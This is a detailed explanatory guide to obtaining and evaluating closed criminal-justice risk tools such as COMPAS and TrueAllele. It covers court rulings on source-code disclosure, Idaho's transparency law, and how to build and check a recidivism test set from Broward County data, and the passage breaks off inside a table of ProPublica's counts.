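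An application usually sets out the research question, the fields needed, who will handle the data and how they will store it. University researchers also need approval from an ethics board. The agency and the researchers then sign an agreement on how the data will be used and secured. The publication clause deserves the closest reading, because it may go beyond a privacy check for identifiable people and let the agency veto a draft, which the agency could use to suppress a bad result.

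The main weakness of this route is that an agency can share only what it has. Bernalillo County, for example, could not give Severson the COMPAS weights. An agency can also refuse, and it has a reason to do so if it suspects its tool performs badly.

### Court discovery and protective orders

A party to a court case can ask a judge to order disclosure of material that no agency will release. The defense serves a subpoena or files a motion for the model, and the owner usually answers that the model is a trade secret. The judge then weighs the defendant's need against the harm to the owner. Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, the standard article on the subject, gives an example of that need, which Michaels (2023) repeats in *Elevating Corporate Profits over Individual Liberty*. A New York prisoner who had been denied parole found an error in the inputs to his risk score, but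 he could not show that the error mattered because the developer kept the weights secret.

Judges can also order disclosure without making the secret public, by issuing a protective order. Named people can then see the confidential material, and they can be punished if they pass it on. Companies in patent suits routinely rely on these orders. A patent holder who suspects that a rival's program uses its invention asks for the source code, the human-readable instructions that make up the program. The rival objects that the code is its most valuable secret, but judges generally order it to produce the code. A standard term puts the code on a standalone computer and lets the owner's staff watch the person reading it.

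Michaels finds it perverse that judges accept trade secret claims more often in criminal cases than in patent suits. A patent holder may compete directly with the company whose code it wants to read, while a criminal defendant has no competing product and may lose his liberty. According to a review in Jotwell, Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognize a trade secret privilege at all.

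### Rulings on DNA software

Most of the criminal rulings concern DNA software, and many concern one program, TrueAllele. A crime-scene sample often mixes DNA from several people, and TrueAllele estimates how much more likely the mixture is if a suspect contributed to it than if a random person did. Its owner, Cybergenetics, keeps the source code secret. Crime labs that used the program and researchers who published peer-reviewed studies of it had no access to the code, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

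California judges have mostly sided with the program's owner. In the murder case against Martell Chubbs, the California Court of Appeal (2015) overturned an order to disclose TrueAllele's code. Four years later the same court heard an appeal from Billy Ray Johnson, convicted by a Kern County jury of a series of burglaries and sexual assaults. TrueAllele's inventor, Mark Perlin, and a county analyst had both run the program on the same samples and got different figures. For a stain on a shirt, Perlin reported odds of 740 million and the analyst a range of 43 to 100 million. For a bathtub handle, Perlin reported 550, which was inconclusive under the analyst's rules.

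In *People v. Johnson*, the defense lawyer asked for a program's code and offered to sign a protective order. Under California's rules, the owner first has to prove that the information is a trade secret. The defense must then make a specific showing that it needs the information, and the owner can respond by explaining why a protective order would not be enough. The trial judge refused the request at the second step because the lawyer had filed no expert declaration on what the code would reveal. In 2019, the California Court of Appeal acknowledged a strong showing that the program had produced arguably inconsistent results. It did not decide whether the refusal was wrong, because it thought the other evidence of guilt was overwhelming. The opinion is unpublished, so lawyers in California generally cannot cite it. The practical lesson is that a request for a model should include an expert's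 sworn statement naming the question that only the model can answer.

Corey Pickett's lawyers filed such a statement in a New Jersey murder case. Cybergenetics had offered to let their expert, Nathaniel Adams, inspect the code, but only under video surveillance, with handwritten notes and an automatic $1,000,000 fine for a breach. The code has about 170,000 lines, and Perlin estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. Adams objected that he could not run the code or consult other specialists by email. The defense drafted its own order, which kept the material confidential and excluded competitors but let Adams use software and save excerpts.

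In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ruled that a defendant facing evidence from novel DNA software may see its code under a protective order if he shows a particular need for it, and that Pickett had done so. It told trial judges to consider, among other things, whether an expert supports the request, how precise the request is and how the owner can be protected. To deter leaks, the court suggested license suspension, professional discipline and criminal contempt, according to Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*.

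The judges drew on what had happened when courts opened other programs to review. The most telling example was FST, developed by New York City's medical examiner. According to a brief in the case from the advocacy group Upturn, Adams reviewed FST's code and found that it did not carry out the methods described in its validation studies. The opinion also cites coding errors in a rival program, STRmix, but that example is weaker because the makers of STRmix (2021) replied that some of the briefs' statements about it were incorrect.

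Three weeks after *Pickett*, Judge Donetta Ambrose of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania followed it in *United States v. Ellis* (2021). Prosecutors had asked her to quash a subpoena for the TrueAllele code. She noted that the DNA evidence was central to the prosecution and let the subpoena stand, subject to a protective order. Defense experts read the code, but the defendant, Lafon Ellis, later pleaded guilty, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

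The most recent decision favors the owner. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware ruled against Hunter Anderson, whose DNA TrueAllele had linked to a gun. Bove (2026), in *United States v. Anderson*, held that prosecutors could show the program was reliable without giving the defense its source code. The question under the federal test for expert evidence, known as the *Daubert* standard, was whether the defense could test the program, and Bove pointed to what Anderson's lawyers already had:

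- the algorithm that the code carries out;
- a chance to use a computer running TrueAllele, with the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others;
- a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes;
- results from five unaffiliated programs on the same evidence.

Bove wrote that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device" and referred defendants to the ordinary disclosure rules. Another judge could therefore still enforce a subpoena, as Ambrose did, though it will be harder to persuade a judge that the code is necessary. New Jersey's state courts can still follow *Pickett*.

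Cybergenetics says in a presentation on its own cases that it has given defendants the code under "suitable protective orders", so it objects mainly to the terms of disclosure. *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, a Forensic Magazine article apparently by the company, also argues that running the software on data is better than spending ten years reading its code.

That argument works well for DNA software but less well for risk tools. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and quickly learn whether the program identifies them. Testing a risk tool requires years of scores and outcomes from real defendants, which a defense lawyer rarely has. But a chance to run the software would be more useful to someone challenging COMPAS than it was to Anderson. Because the COMPAS violence score has so few inputs, a lawyer who could enter made-up cases would soon see how much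 an extra year of age or another arrest changes it.

### Flores v. Stanford

In 2018, New Yorkers serving life sentences for crimes they had committed as minors sued the members of the state parole board. State rules require the board to consider COMPAS scores and to explain any denial of release that departs from them. The plaintiffs argue that COMPAS sometimes counts youth toward a higher risk of violence, and that the board relies on the scores without knowing how the tool uses age. One plaintiff, L'Mani Delima, was 26 and had committed his crime at 13. The board had denied him parole three times, and COMPAS rated him a high risk for felony violence.

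Northpointe was not a defendant, but its documents were at the center of the case. It had already produced material confirming that age is an input, and that material did not show how much age counts. On February 12, 2021, the magistrate judge, Judith McCarthy, ordered the company to produce more. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a later opinion by McCarthy, describes the two things she ordered:

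- the norm group data, a collection of information about offenders from several jurisdictions, which Northpointe uses to build its models and to convert raw scores into the results that parole officials see;
- the regression models for the general and violent recidivism scales.

The regression models and norm group data are nearly everything that the 2012 *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* leaves out. The models should contain the weights, and the data appears to include at least some of the cases Northpointe used to derive those weights.

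Eight named lawyers could see the material, but they could not show it to their clients or discuss it with them. Nobody could file it publicly or use it outside the case, and the lawyers had to return or destroy it when the case ended. An outside expert could see it only if Northpointe consented or the judge overruled its objection.

Northpointe objected when the plaintiffs chose Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and one of Wang's co-authors. She had said publicly that she was trying to work out the COMPAS formula and that the company should go out of business. Northpointe told the judge that giving her access would threaten its "very existence".

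McCarthy overruled the objection on September 28, 2021. She found Rudin's remarks troubling but saw no evidence that Rudin would break her word. Rudin had never worked for a competitor, had little to gain from a leak and would face serious professional consequences for one. The plaintiffs' lawyers could not interpret the models without an expert. Owners of closed tools will tend to distrust their best-informed critics with confidential material, but the ruling means that criticism alone does not disqualify those critics from seeing it.

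McCarthy added conditions and asked the parties to draft a further order with these as the minimum terms. Northpointe had to produce the material to Rudin on paper. Rudin could not copy, scan or "manipulate" it, had to destroy her notes at the end and could not use the information in any other project. These terms would let an expert read the weights and work out a few scores by hand, which may be enough to show how the tool treats a 13-year-old's arrest. But they would make it very hard to rerun the regressions or check the norm group data for errors, because both require the data on a computer.

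The case has not resolved whether the COMPAS formulas are a trade secret. In their written arguments, the plaintiffs accepted that they were, and when their lawyers raised doubts at the hearing, McCarthy ruled that it was too late. There is also no public finding on how COMPAS treats youth. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, the judge ordered settlement talks in February 2023, and the parties were in mediation that May. The Clearinghouse still lists the case as ongoing. A settlement could leave everything the experts learned under seal.

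### Idaho's 2019 law

Idaho is the only state whose legislature has directly addressed trade secret claims for these tools. *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), a notice from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls Idaho's law the first state law of its kind. The law's sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, told the records-request site MuckRock that companies were claiming trade secrets to avoid disclosure (*Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*).

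Under the Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Code § 19-1910*, everything the builder used to build or validate a pretrial tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. If a court has considered a score, a party to the criminal case may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's result. Builders and users may not invoke trade secrets to block discovery of materials used to build or validate the tool in a criminal or civil case, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019).

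The 2019 law's ban on trade secret defenses is narrower than EPIC's summary of it, because the ban applies only to discovery, which requires a lawsuit or a prosecution. A researcher who files a records request can cite the law's public inspection requirement, but the agency can respond with the trade secret exemption in the Public Records Act. The researcher has the better argument, since the 2019 law deals specifically with these tools, but its text does not state which rule prevails. The law also covers only tools for bail and pretrial release, so it would not help a prisoner in the position of the *Flores* plaintiffs.

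The original bill would have gone further, requiring developers to prove that a tool was free of bias before anyone used it and opening the source code to the public. Its sponsor writes in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that the strongest resistance came once it became clear that nobody could show the tools were free of bias.

There is little evidence of the effect of Idaho's 2019 law. The clearest change in the state since then came from the Idaho Supreme Court, which ordered that judges may consider only approved pretrial tools from January 1, 2025. *In re Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools* (2024) names the VPRAI and the PSA as validated. Both have public formulas, as the law would favor, but the court's stated reason was that validated tools are best practice. Using either tool doesn't guarantee full compliance with the law. The PSA's owner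 has not published the tool's development data, which a literal reading of the law would require.

### European and federal rules

The European Union's AI Act was adopted in 2024 and took effect in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It classifies systems as high-risk if law enforcement authorities use them to assess the risk of reoffending from broader information. Developers of high-risk systems must document how the system works, test its accuracy and examine the data for bias. A simple points table may not meet the Act's definition of AI.

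Even where the Act applies, it mostly gives access to regulators. They can demand the source code if documents and tests are not enough, but they have to protect trade secrets. Law enforcement systems are registered in a section of the EU's database that the public cannot see. A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, but not for the model's weights. The Act originally set the high-risk duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so the start date may have changed.

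In August 2025, the committee that drafts the US federal evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses when no expert presents it. Neither the proposal nor the existing expert rule would do much for someone with a high risk score, because the Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply at sentencing or bail hearings. An owner could therefore claim a trade secret privilege at a hearing where the defendant could not insist on proof that the tool is reliable. The *Ellis* and *Flores* rulings are more useful models for such a defendant than *Anderson*, because they rest on a party's need for information rather than the standard for admitting evidence at trial.

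### What an agency should put in the contract

An agency can avoid much of this litigation by asking for access before it signs or renews a contract, while the company still wants the sale. The clauses in the table would cover most of what an outside evaluator needs.

| Clause | What it should provide | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Item-level data | The agency owns every answer, raw score and decile, and can export them with dates | Without the answers, nobody can recompute a score or trace an error |
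| Version history | A dated log of changes to questions, weights, norm groups and cut-offs, with the version recorded on each score | A validation study of one version may not apply to the next |
| Model access | The weights or, failing that, a test copy that accepts invented cases | Staff and defense lawyers can see what a correction would do |
| Publication | The agency and outside researchers may publish test results without the company's approval | A company could otherwise block an unfavorable study |
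| Confidentiality | A list of the documents that are secret, and a statement that scores and outcomes are not | Officials will not have to guess when a records request arrives |
| Litigation | The company will produce the model under a standard protective order | Defendants will not spend months negotiating terms, as Pickett did |
| End of contract | The agency keeps a usable copy of all its data | Follow-up studies often start after a tool has gone |

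The version clause addresses a problem from *Pickett*, where Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in the case was newer than every validation study the state had cited. An agency with little bargaining power should prioritize the item-level data and the right to publish, because together they allow a full test of accuracy even if the weights stay secret.

### The owners' objections and the cost of secrecy

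Companies fear copying most, and with COMPAS they have some reason to. Michaels's argument that an expert who examined an AI tool would be unlikely to build a competing product, because such tools are hard to recreate, may hold for a large machine-learning system but not for a short linear formula. A court can better address the fear by choosing reviewers who do not work for competitors and punishing any leak. McCarthy also doubted that Rudin could disclose the material by accident, since it consisted of specific values.

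Another objection is that people who knew the weights could change their answers to lower their scores. This is a real problem for questions about friends or drug use, because officials often cannot check the answers. It does not apply to age or prior arrests, which come from records, and Arnold Ventures has published the PSA's points without that risk. People could also game a closed tool to some extent, since most would guess that admitting to criminal friends will not help them. Even where gaming is a reason not to publish the weights, it does not justify withholding them from an expert who would review them under seal.

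Privacy is the strongest objection to releasing data, but it hardly applies to the model's weights, which don't describe individuals. Removing names does not fully protect people, because a date of birth and an arrest date may be enough to find someone in public court records. An agency can replace dates with ages and the number of days to the next arrest and still give evaluators what they need for most tests. It can also restrict the answers about mental health or drug use to people who sign a research agreement.

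Sealed access therefore meets most of the objections, but it keeps the results from everyone outside the case. If Rudin had found a serious error in the COMPAS formulas, McCarthy's terms would have stopped her from publishing it or warning the Wisconsin courts. She would also find it hard to publish an independent reconstruction of the formulas, because McCarthy warned her not to give even the impression of using what she had read.

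This secrecy can then count against a defendant, as it did in *Anderson*. One of Anderson's experts had read the TrueAllele code under a protective order in the *Ellis* case. Bove noted that the expert had identified no specific flaw from that review, and that Anderson had not asked for relief from the order so that the expert could present one. Bove took this as further evidence that the demand for the code lacked merit.

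A court can seal a model and still publish what reviewers found in it. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's highest court ordered the maker of a breathalyzer to submit its source code to independent review. The court's published opinion described the errors the reviewers found.

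## Building a test set from public records

ProPublica's reporters had the Broward scores, but to check the scores' accuracy they had to work out who had committed a new offense. Their choices determined who was in the test set and what counted as a failure. Most of these choices come up whenever an agency releases a tool's scores without outcomes.

### From a score to a criminal record

The reporters searched the website of the county's clerk of courts up to April 1, 2016, and downloaded about 80,000 criminal records. They matched each record to a score by first name, last name and date of birth, as researchers at Florida State University had done in a 2010 study of COMPAS in the same county. Jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state showed when each person was in custody.

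Matching records by name can miss a later arrest if the name is misspelled, or merge two people who share a name and birth date. ProPublica found errors in 15 of 400 randomly sampled cases (3.75%). Errors unrelated to the scores blur the difference between high and low scorers, which makes the tool look slightly less accurate than it is. If clerks misspell some groups' names more often than others', the errors can also distort comparisons between groups.

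Local records also miss events elsewhere. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, could not tell whether people who left Florida and committed a crime in another state would reappear in the data, or what happened to the records of people who died. Both groups are probably counted as not having reoffended.

The evaluator next has to find the charge that triggered the screening, because only later offenses count as reoffending. Nothing in the Broward data reliably linked a score to a case, so ProPublica accepted any case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment and dropped people who had none. Wang and colleagues looked for the most recent charge on or before the assessment date, treated all charges from that day as one offense, and also dropped people with no charge within 30 days.

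An evaluator who counts every charge filed after an assessment can mistake an earlier crime for a new one. Suppose police arrest a man on May 1, an official scores him on May 2, and the prosecutor files another charge over the same incident on May 20. The evaluator would record the May 20 charge as a new offense within three weeks of the assessment. To prevent this, ProPublica ignored later charges for crimes committed before the assessment.

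Some people also have several scores. Among the 11,757 people whom officials had scored before trial, Barenstein found 688 with more than one assessment date, and ProPublica seems to have kept one date for each. When Wang and colleagues found two scores for one person on the same day, they kept the score with the larger identification number. That rule is arbitrary, but they published it, so other researchers can repeat it or test a different one.

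### Arrest, charge or conviction

ProPublica based its definition of recidivism on a 2009 study by Northpointe, which counted arrests that involved fingerprinting, a charge and a court filing. The reporters took this to mean an offense that led to a jail booking. They left out traffic tickets, some violations of local ordinances and arrests for failing to appear in court. They used the FBI's list of violent crimes to define violent recidivism: murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

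Arrests are the quickest outcome to collect, but they depend on what the police do as well as what the person does. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that police patrol some neighborhoods more heavily than others, so rearrest is a flawed measure of reoffending and its errors are related to race. They cite research that found such differences even in arrests for violent crime, which some researchers had proposed as an unbiased measure. Some studies also use people's own reports of their offenses, but an evaluator working from court files cannot.

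Counting only convictions excludes many people whom police arrested without good evidence. It also excludes guilty people whose cases prosecutors dropped, and convictions appear later than arrests. If police arrest someone 23 months after the assessment, the verdict may not come until the third year, so the evaluator needs court records that run well past the end of the follow-up period.

Wang and colleagues could apply their conviction rule only to the Kentucky data. In Broward they counted any new charge, because they had no conviction information for later charges. They noted that restricting the Broward data to convictions would have shrunk their sample from 1,954 records to 1,297.

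The two-year recidivism rate was 45.5% in the Broward data and 20.4% in Kentucky. Different definitions of recidivism account for an unknown part of this gap, so we can't conclude that defendants in Broward reoffend more than twice as often.

### Six months or two years

ProPublica used a two-year window to match the design of the general recidivism score. Wang and colleagues also tested a six-month window, which cut the Broward recidivism rate from 45.5% to 21.8%. The rate for violent offenses fell from 21.0% to 8.4%, or about 164 people out of 1,954. With so few violent reoffenders, a handful of cases can noticeably change a score's measured accuracy.

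The best follow-up window depends on the question. A judge who sets bail wants to know what the defendant will do before the case ends, and in Kentucky the average case took 109 days. Bao and colleagues therefore object that the two-year Broward outcome includes arrests made after a case had closed. Wang and colleagues defend fixed windows because the length of the pretrial period depends on the court. If one county takes three months to try a case and another takes a year, the same person has four times as long to be arrested in the slower county.

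A two-year window is the fair test of whether COMPAS does what Northpointe designed it to do, while a window that ends when the case closes is a better test of its use for bail in Broward. An evaluator who has the date of each new offense can run both tests.

### Time in custody

A man who receives a high risk score of 9 and spends the next two years in prison has almost no chance to commit a new offense in the community. If the evaluator counts him as someone who did not reoffend, the tool appears to have overestimated his risk, but nobody can confirm that. ProPublica subtracted time in jail and prison from the follow-up period, and it kept people with no new offense only if they had been free for two full years.

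Wang and colleagues began the follow-up period at release for people who went to prison over the current charge. Kentucky officials warned them that the state's sentence records might be unreliable, partly because prisoners can leave long before their sentence ends. The researchers reran the analysis as if nobody had gone to prison and got almost the same results. Any evaluator with doubtful custody dates can do the same check.

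Requiring two years of freedom also removes people who spent a long time in custody, who probably faced more serious charges or had longer criminal records. It removes a larger share of people assessed near the end of the data. Barenstein estimated that, among people with no new offense, about 88% of those assessed in mid-January 2014 had been free for two years by the time the records ended, compared with about 71% of those assessed just before April 1, 2014.

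### People the judge did not release

Broward used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial, so some people probably stayed in jail because of their scores. Nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and subtracting custody time does not solve it.

Suppose 100 people score 9. The judge detains 40 of them for the whole period and releases 60, of whom 30 reoffend, so the reoffense rate in the test set is 50%. The true rate for a score of 9 is 30% if none of the 40 detained people would have reoffended, and 70% if all of them would have. No statistical method can narrow that range without an assumption about how the judge chose whom to detain.

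The gap is usually widest at the high scores, where judges detain most people and where the evaluator most needs to know whether the tool is right. Detention may also change how people behave after release. Barenstein cites a study by Cowgill that used the same Broward data and found that scores influenced bail decisions and that longer detention affected whether people later reoffended. An arrest after release may therefore be partly an effect of the score.

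An evaluator can at least report how many people at each score spent most of the follow-up period in custody, and calculate the lowest and highest possible rates as in the example. If some judges release nearly everyone, their cases give a fuller picture of what high scorers do when released.

### Who was left after each filter

The table shows the Broward data as released by the sheriff, in ProPublica's main test set, and in Barenstein's corrected version of that set. Barenstein also worked out most of the counts.

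| Step | People left | Whom it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored in 2013 and 2014 | 18,610 | |
| Keep pretrial scores | 11,757 | 6,853 people scored at parole, probation or another stage |
| Drop the last block of ID numbers | 11,001 | 756 people, for no known reason |
| Keep people with a matching case | 10,331 | 670 more people without usable case or arrest information |
| Apply the two-year rule | 7,214 | 3,115 people with no new offense and less than two years of freedom on record, and 2 with no score category |
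| Apply the same end date to everyone | 6,216 | 998 people who reoffended but whose assessment came after April 1, 2014 |

The 756 people in the third row show why even routine steps need checking. Nobody has explained why they are missing. ID numbers do not follow the order of assessment, and many of these people had two years of records. Barenstein also left them out so that his results would be comparable with the originals.

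Researchers also use a smaller version of the file with 6,172 people, which ProPublica used for analyses that needed details of each defendant's case. Of these people, 2,809 (45.5%) reoffended, so this version appears to have the same problem that the last row of the table corrects.

Wang and colleagues went back to the underlying records for all 11,757 people in ProPublica's Broward County data, rather than using its filtered set of 7,214, and kept 1,954. They excluded the other 9,803 because they lacked a charge near the assessment date, enough follow-up after release, or the information needed to compute the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The researchers do not report how many people each requirement removed.

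These 1,954 people are probably not typical of Broward defendants. Their two-year recidivism rate was 45.5%, well above the 36.2% in the corrected file. Part of the difference may be because the researchers used both arrests and charges to identify new offenses. The requirements for inclusion may also have favored people with longer records. The comparison of COMPAS and the PSA is still fair because it uses the same people for both, but the results may not hold for the other five-sixths of the county's pretrial defendants.

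### The uneven two-year cut-off

The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014, could have two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept people who had either at least two years of freedom on record or a new offense within two years. People assessed after April 1, 2014, could therefore be included only if they had reoffended.

For example, two people might be assessed on October 1, 2014. If police arrest one of them in January 2015, he stays in the data as a reoffender. If the other has no new arrest by April 2016, she is dropped because she has only 18 months of follow-up. Keeping people like him while dropping people like her inflates the reoffending rate in the data.

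Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who did the work independently of his job, found the mistake by plotting the number of people in the file by assessment date. No one assessed after the cut-off should have been in the file, but 998 such people remained, all of whom had reoffended. He removed them and recalculated the main results, counting scores of 5 or more as high risk.

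| Measure | Original file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of people rated 5 or more who reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| Share of people rated 4 or less who did not reoffend | 69% | 76% |
| Share of all people rated correctly | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |

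The correction did not change the false positive rate, because that rate depends only on people who did not reoffend and the correction removed none of them. In both files, 1,282 of the 3,963 people without a new offense in the two years had a score of 5 or more.

The false negative rate depends on people who did reoffend, so mistakenly including 998 extra reoffenders could have changed it. It stayed almost the same because 62% of them scored 5 or more, close to the 63% among the other reoffenders. These two figures might have been far apart if, for example, Broward had changed its norm group in mid-2014.

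The ROC curve also stayed the same, as did the main pattern in the racial error rates that made the data famous. But the original file overstates the recidivism rate at every score from 1 to 10. Among people with scores of 5 or more, 2,035 of 3,317 (61%) had reoffended in the original file. In the corrected file, 1,412 of 2,694 (52%) had reoffended within two years. The original file is therefore a poor basis for telling a judge how often people with a score of 7 reoffend.

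Barenstein's correction is simple but leaves a smaller imbalance, because people without a new offense still need two years outside custody to be included, while reoffenders do not. He also tested an earlier end date, January 15, 2014, which removes most of this imbalance, and the recidivism rate barely changed, to 36.3%.

A survival analysis doesn't require choosing an end date, because it follows each person for as long as the records allow. It uses the 18 months of data from the woman in the example instead of discarding them. With this method, Barenstein got a two-year recidivism rate of 34% for all 10,331 people. ProPublica had also run a survival analysis on more than 10,000 people, so that part of its study did not depend on the faulty rule.

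The mistake went unnoticed for three years, although the reporters had published their data and code. Northpointe missed it when it used the same files in its 2016 rebuttal, as did two criminologists and a court official in a separate reply that year. An outsider eventually found the error in the published files, and could not have done so if the reporters had released only their conclusions.

The files have other traps:

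- ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, so people were roughly one to three years younger on the day of the assessment than the file shows. This matters in any attempt to work out how COMPAS uses age.
- One of the files for violent recidivism leaves out everyone who committed only a nonviolent new offense. These people should count as not having reoffended violently, so the file overstates the violent recidivism rate.
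- Very few people have assessment dates in June and July 2013. The gap was already in the scores that the county supplied.

### One county as a standard test

Computer scientists who develop methods for making predictions fairer often use the Broward data to show that their methods work, even when they aren't studying COMPAS. Bao and colleagues, a group that includes criminal justice researchers and computer scientists, argue against this practice.

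Part of their argument is about the problems already described with arrests, follow-up periods and detained people. A method that scores well on the file has learned to predict these flawed outcome records. Other researchers have proposed statistical corrections, but these require some idea of how large the errors are, and there is no true record of offending to check the file against.

Bao and colleagues also criticize how researchers use the file. Some treat a high-risk prediction as the desirable result because it is labeled "positive" in the data. Others treat being granted bail as a good outcome for the defendant, although many people cannot afford to pay it. Bao and colleagues blame publishing habits in part. Authors may have less than a week to answer reviewers, which favors free, ready-to-use data sets, and leaving out a familiar benchmark can lead to rejection. Bao and colleagues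 recommend well-designed simulations for papers that only need to demonstrate a method.

They direct their criticism at papers that propose methods and exempt work that investigates a particular data set, so it doesn't rule out using the Broward data to study COMPAS in Broward. The file is still valuable to an evaluator of COMPAS because it contains real scores from a closed tool.

The criticism weakens the apparent agreement among the many papers that use the file. Their results do not independently confirm one another, because they come from the same 7,214 people and share any fault in the data. Estimates of recidivism rates, or of the share of high scorers who reoffended, need to be redone if they used the original two-year file. Barenstein's correction leaves comparisons of false positive and false negative rates mostly unchanged, but those comparisons still depend on arrests and on which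 defendants judges released.

Even a perfect file from Broward County would cover only 2013 and 2014, so it could not show how COMPAS performs on prisoners in Wisconsin or how a revised version performs anywhere. The general recidivism scale seems to have been developed for people on parole, as Wang and colleagues note, so Broward was using it on a different population.

### Other public data

No well-known public data set newer than the COMPAS data contains a closed tool's scores. In *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset*, Mohler (2024) cites an estimate that the COMPAS data is the second most used data set in research on algorithmic fairness. He recommends records from Georgia as an alternative and does not mention any newer release of a commercial tool's scores. A less well-known release may exist, so an evaluator should ask the agency that uses the tool before giving up.

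The Georgia records cover 25,835 people who left prison on parole from 2013 to 2015. The state supplied them for the National Institute of Justice's 2021 *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*. The outcome is a new felony or misdemeanor arrest within three years of the start of supervision. The organizers excluded about 8% of the original group, including people who had moved to another state for supervision, died, or could not be linked to the state's criminal records. The Broward files may wrongly count some people like these as successes.

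The data includes a risk score from 1 to 10, assigned at the start of parole supervision, but the National Institute of Justice does not name the tool that produced it. The tool is probably Georgia's own. *Developing and Implementing Automated Risk Assessments in Parole* (Meredith, Speir and Johnson, 2007) describes how the state's parole board developed an automated assessment to set supervision levels. The records therefore can't be used to test COMPAS or the LS/CMI, but they are useful for building open models and practicing evaluation methods.

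Public records also need careful handling. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) reports that 45% of the rows in its parole data lacked at least one value and that 58% of the people had a new arrest within three years. A parole board had already decided to release everyone in the data, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

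Some of the inputs also describe events after release, such as drug tests and employment during supervision. In a decision tree Ingram and colleagues built, the most important input was the share of days a person had worked while on parole. A parole board could not have known that when deciding whether to release someone, so accuracy figures from such a model overstate how well it would work at that point.

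### A checklist for judging a test set

Most of these checks take only a few minutes if the evaluator has published a description of the data. Readers should ask the evaluator for any missing answers before relying on the results.

- **Losses:** How many people did each filter remove, and why? Do the people who remain have higher or lower scores than the people who dropped out?
- **Matching:** How did the evaluator link scores to criminal records, and how many links did someone check by hand? Would an arrest in the next county or state appear?
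- **Outcome:** Does reoffending mean an arrest, a charge or a conviction, and did the developer design the score to predict the same thing?
- **Follow-up:** Did everyone have the same amount of time to reoffend? Plot the recidivism rate by month of assessment. In the original Broward file it jumps from about 35% to almost 100% in April 2014.
- **Custody:** Did the evaluator subtract time in jail and prison, and for reoffenders as well as for everyone else?
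- **Detention:** How many people at each score did judges keep in jail, and how much could the results change if those people had gone free?
- **Version:** Which version of the tool, norm group and cut-offs produced the scores?
- **Repeatability:** Can another researcher rebuild the test set from the original records and get the same number of people?

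## Measuring a closed tool from its scores and outcomes

Once an evaluator has built a test set, they can measure the tool mostly by counting. Each row of the test set lists a person's score, whether they reoffended during the follow-up period, and their group. The calculations don't use the tool's weights, so the same method works for COMPAS, the PSA, or a judge who writes down a guess from 1 to 10.

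### Three measures from one table

Suppose a county releases the risk bands and later arrests of 200 people, 100 from each of two groups. The counts are invented.

| Score band | Group A: people | Group A: reoffended | Group B: people | Group B: reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| Medium | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| High | 20 | 14 | 40 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 100 | 54 |

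To check calibration, the evaluator compares the two groups' reoffending rates within each row. Among people in the low band, 12 of 40 in Group A and 6 of 20 in Group B reoffended, which is 30% in both. The rate is 50% for both groups in the medium band and 70% for both in the high band, so the tool is calibrated by group.

If medium and high both count as "high risk", the tool wrongly flagged 26 of the 54 people in Group A who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 48%. In Group B it wrongly flagged 32 of 46, or 70%. Among people who did reoffend, it did not flag 12 of 46 in Group A, a false negative rate of 26%, and 6 of 54 in Group B, or 11%.

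The AUC for Group A compares each of the 46 people who reoffended with each of the 54 who did not, which makes 2,484 pairs. The person who reoffended is in the higher band in 1,232 pairs, and the two share a band in 820. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 1,642 out of 2,484, or 0.66. Group B has the same AUC.

This tool ranks people by risk equally well in both groups, and people in the same band reoffend at the same rate whichever group they are in. Yet people who never reoffend are much more likely to be labeled high-risk if they are in Group B, because more of Group B is in the upper bands. Any formula that put the same people in the same bands would produce the same table, so the evaluator can't work out the formula from these figures.

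### ProPublica's counts

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two petty thefts in Broward County. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanors, had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter. She received a COMPAS score of 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools. He received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for a warehouse burglary.

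One pair of cases proves little about a tool, because every imperfect tool ranks some pairs in the wrong order. ProPublica published stronger evidence alongside the story, in counts that class a score of 5 or more as high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
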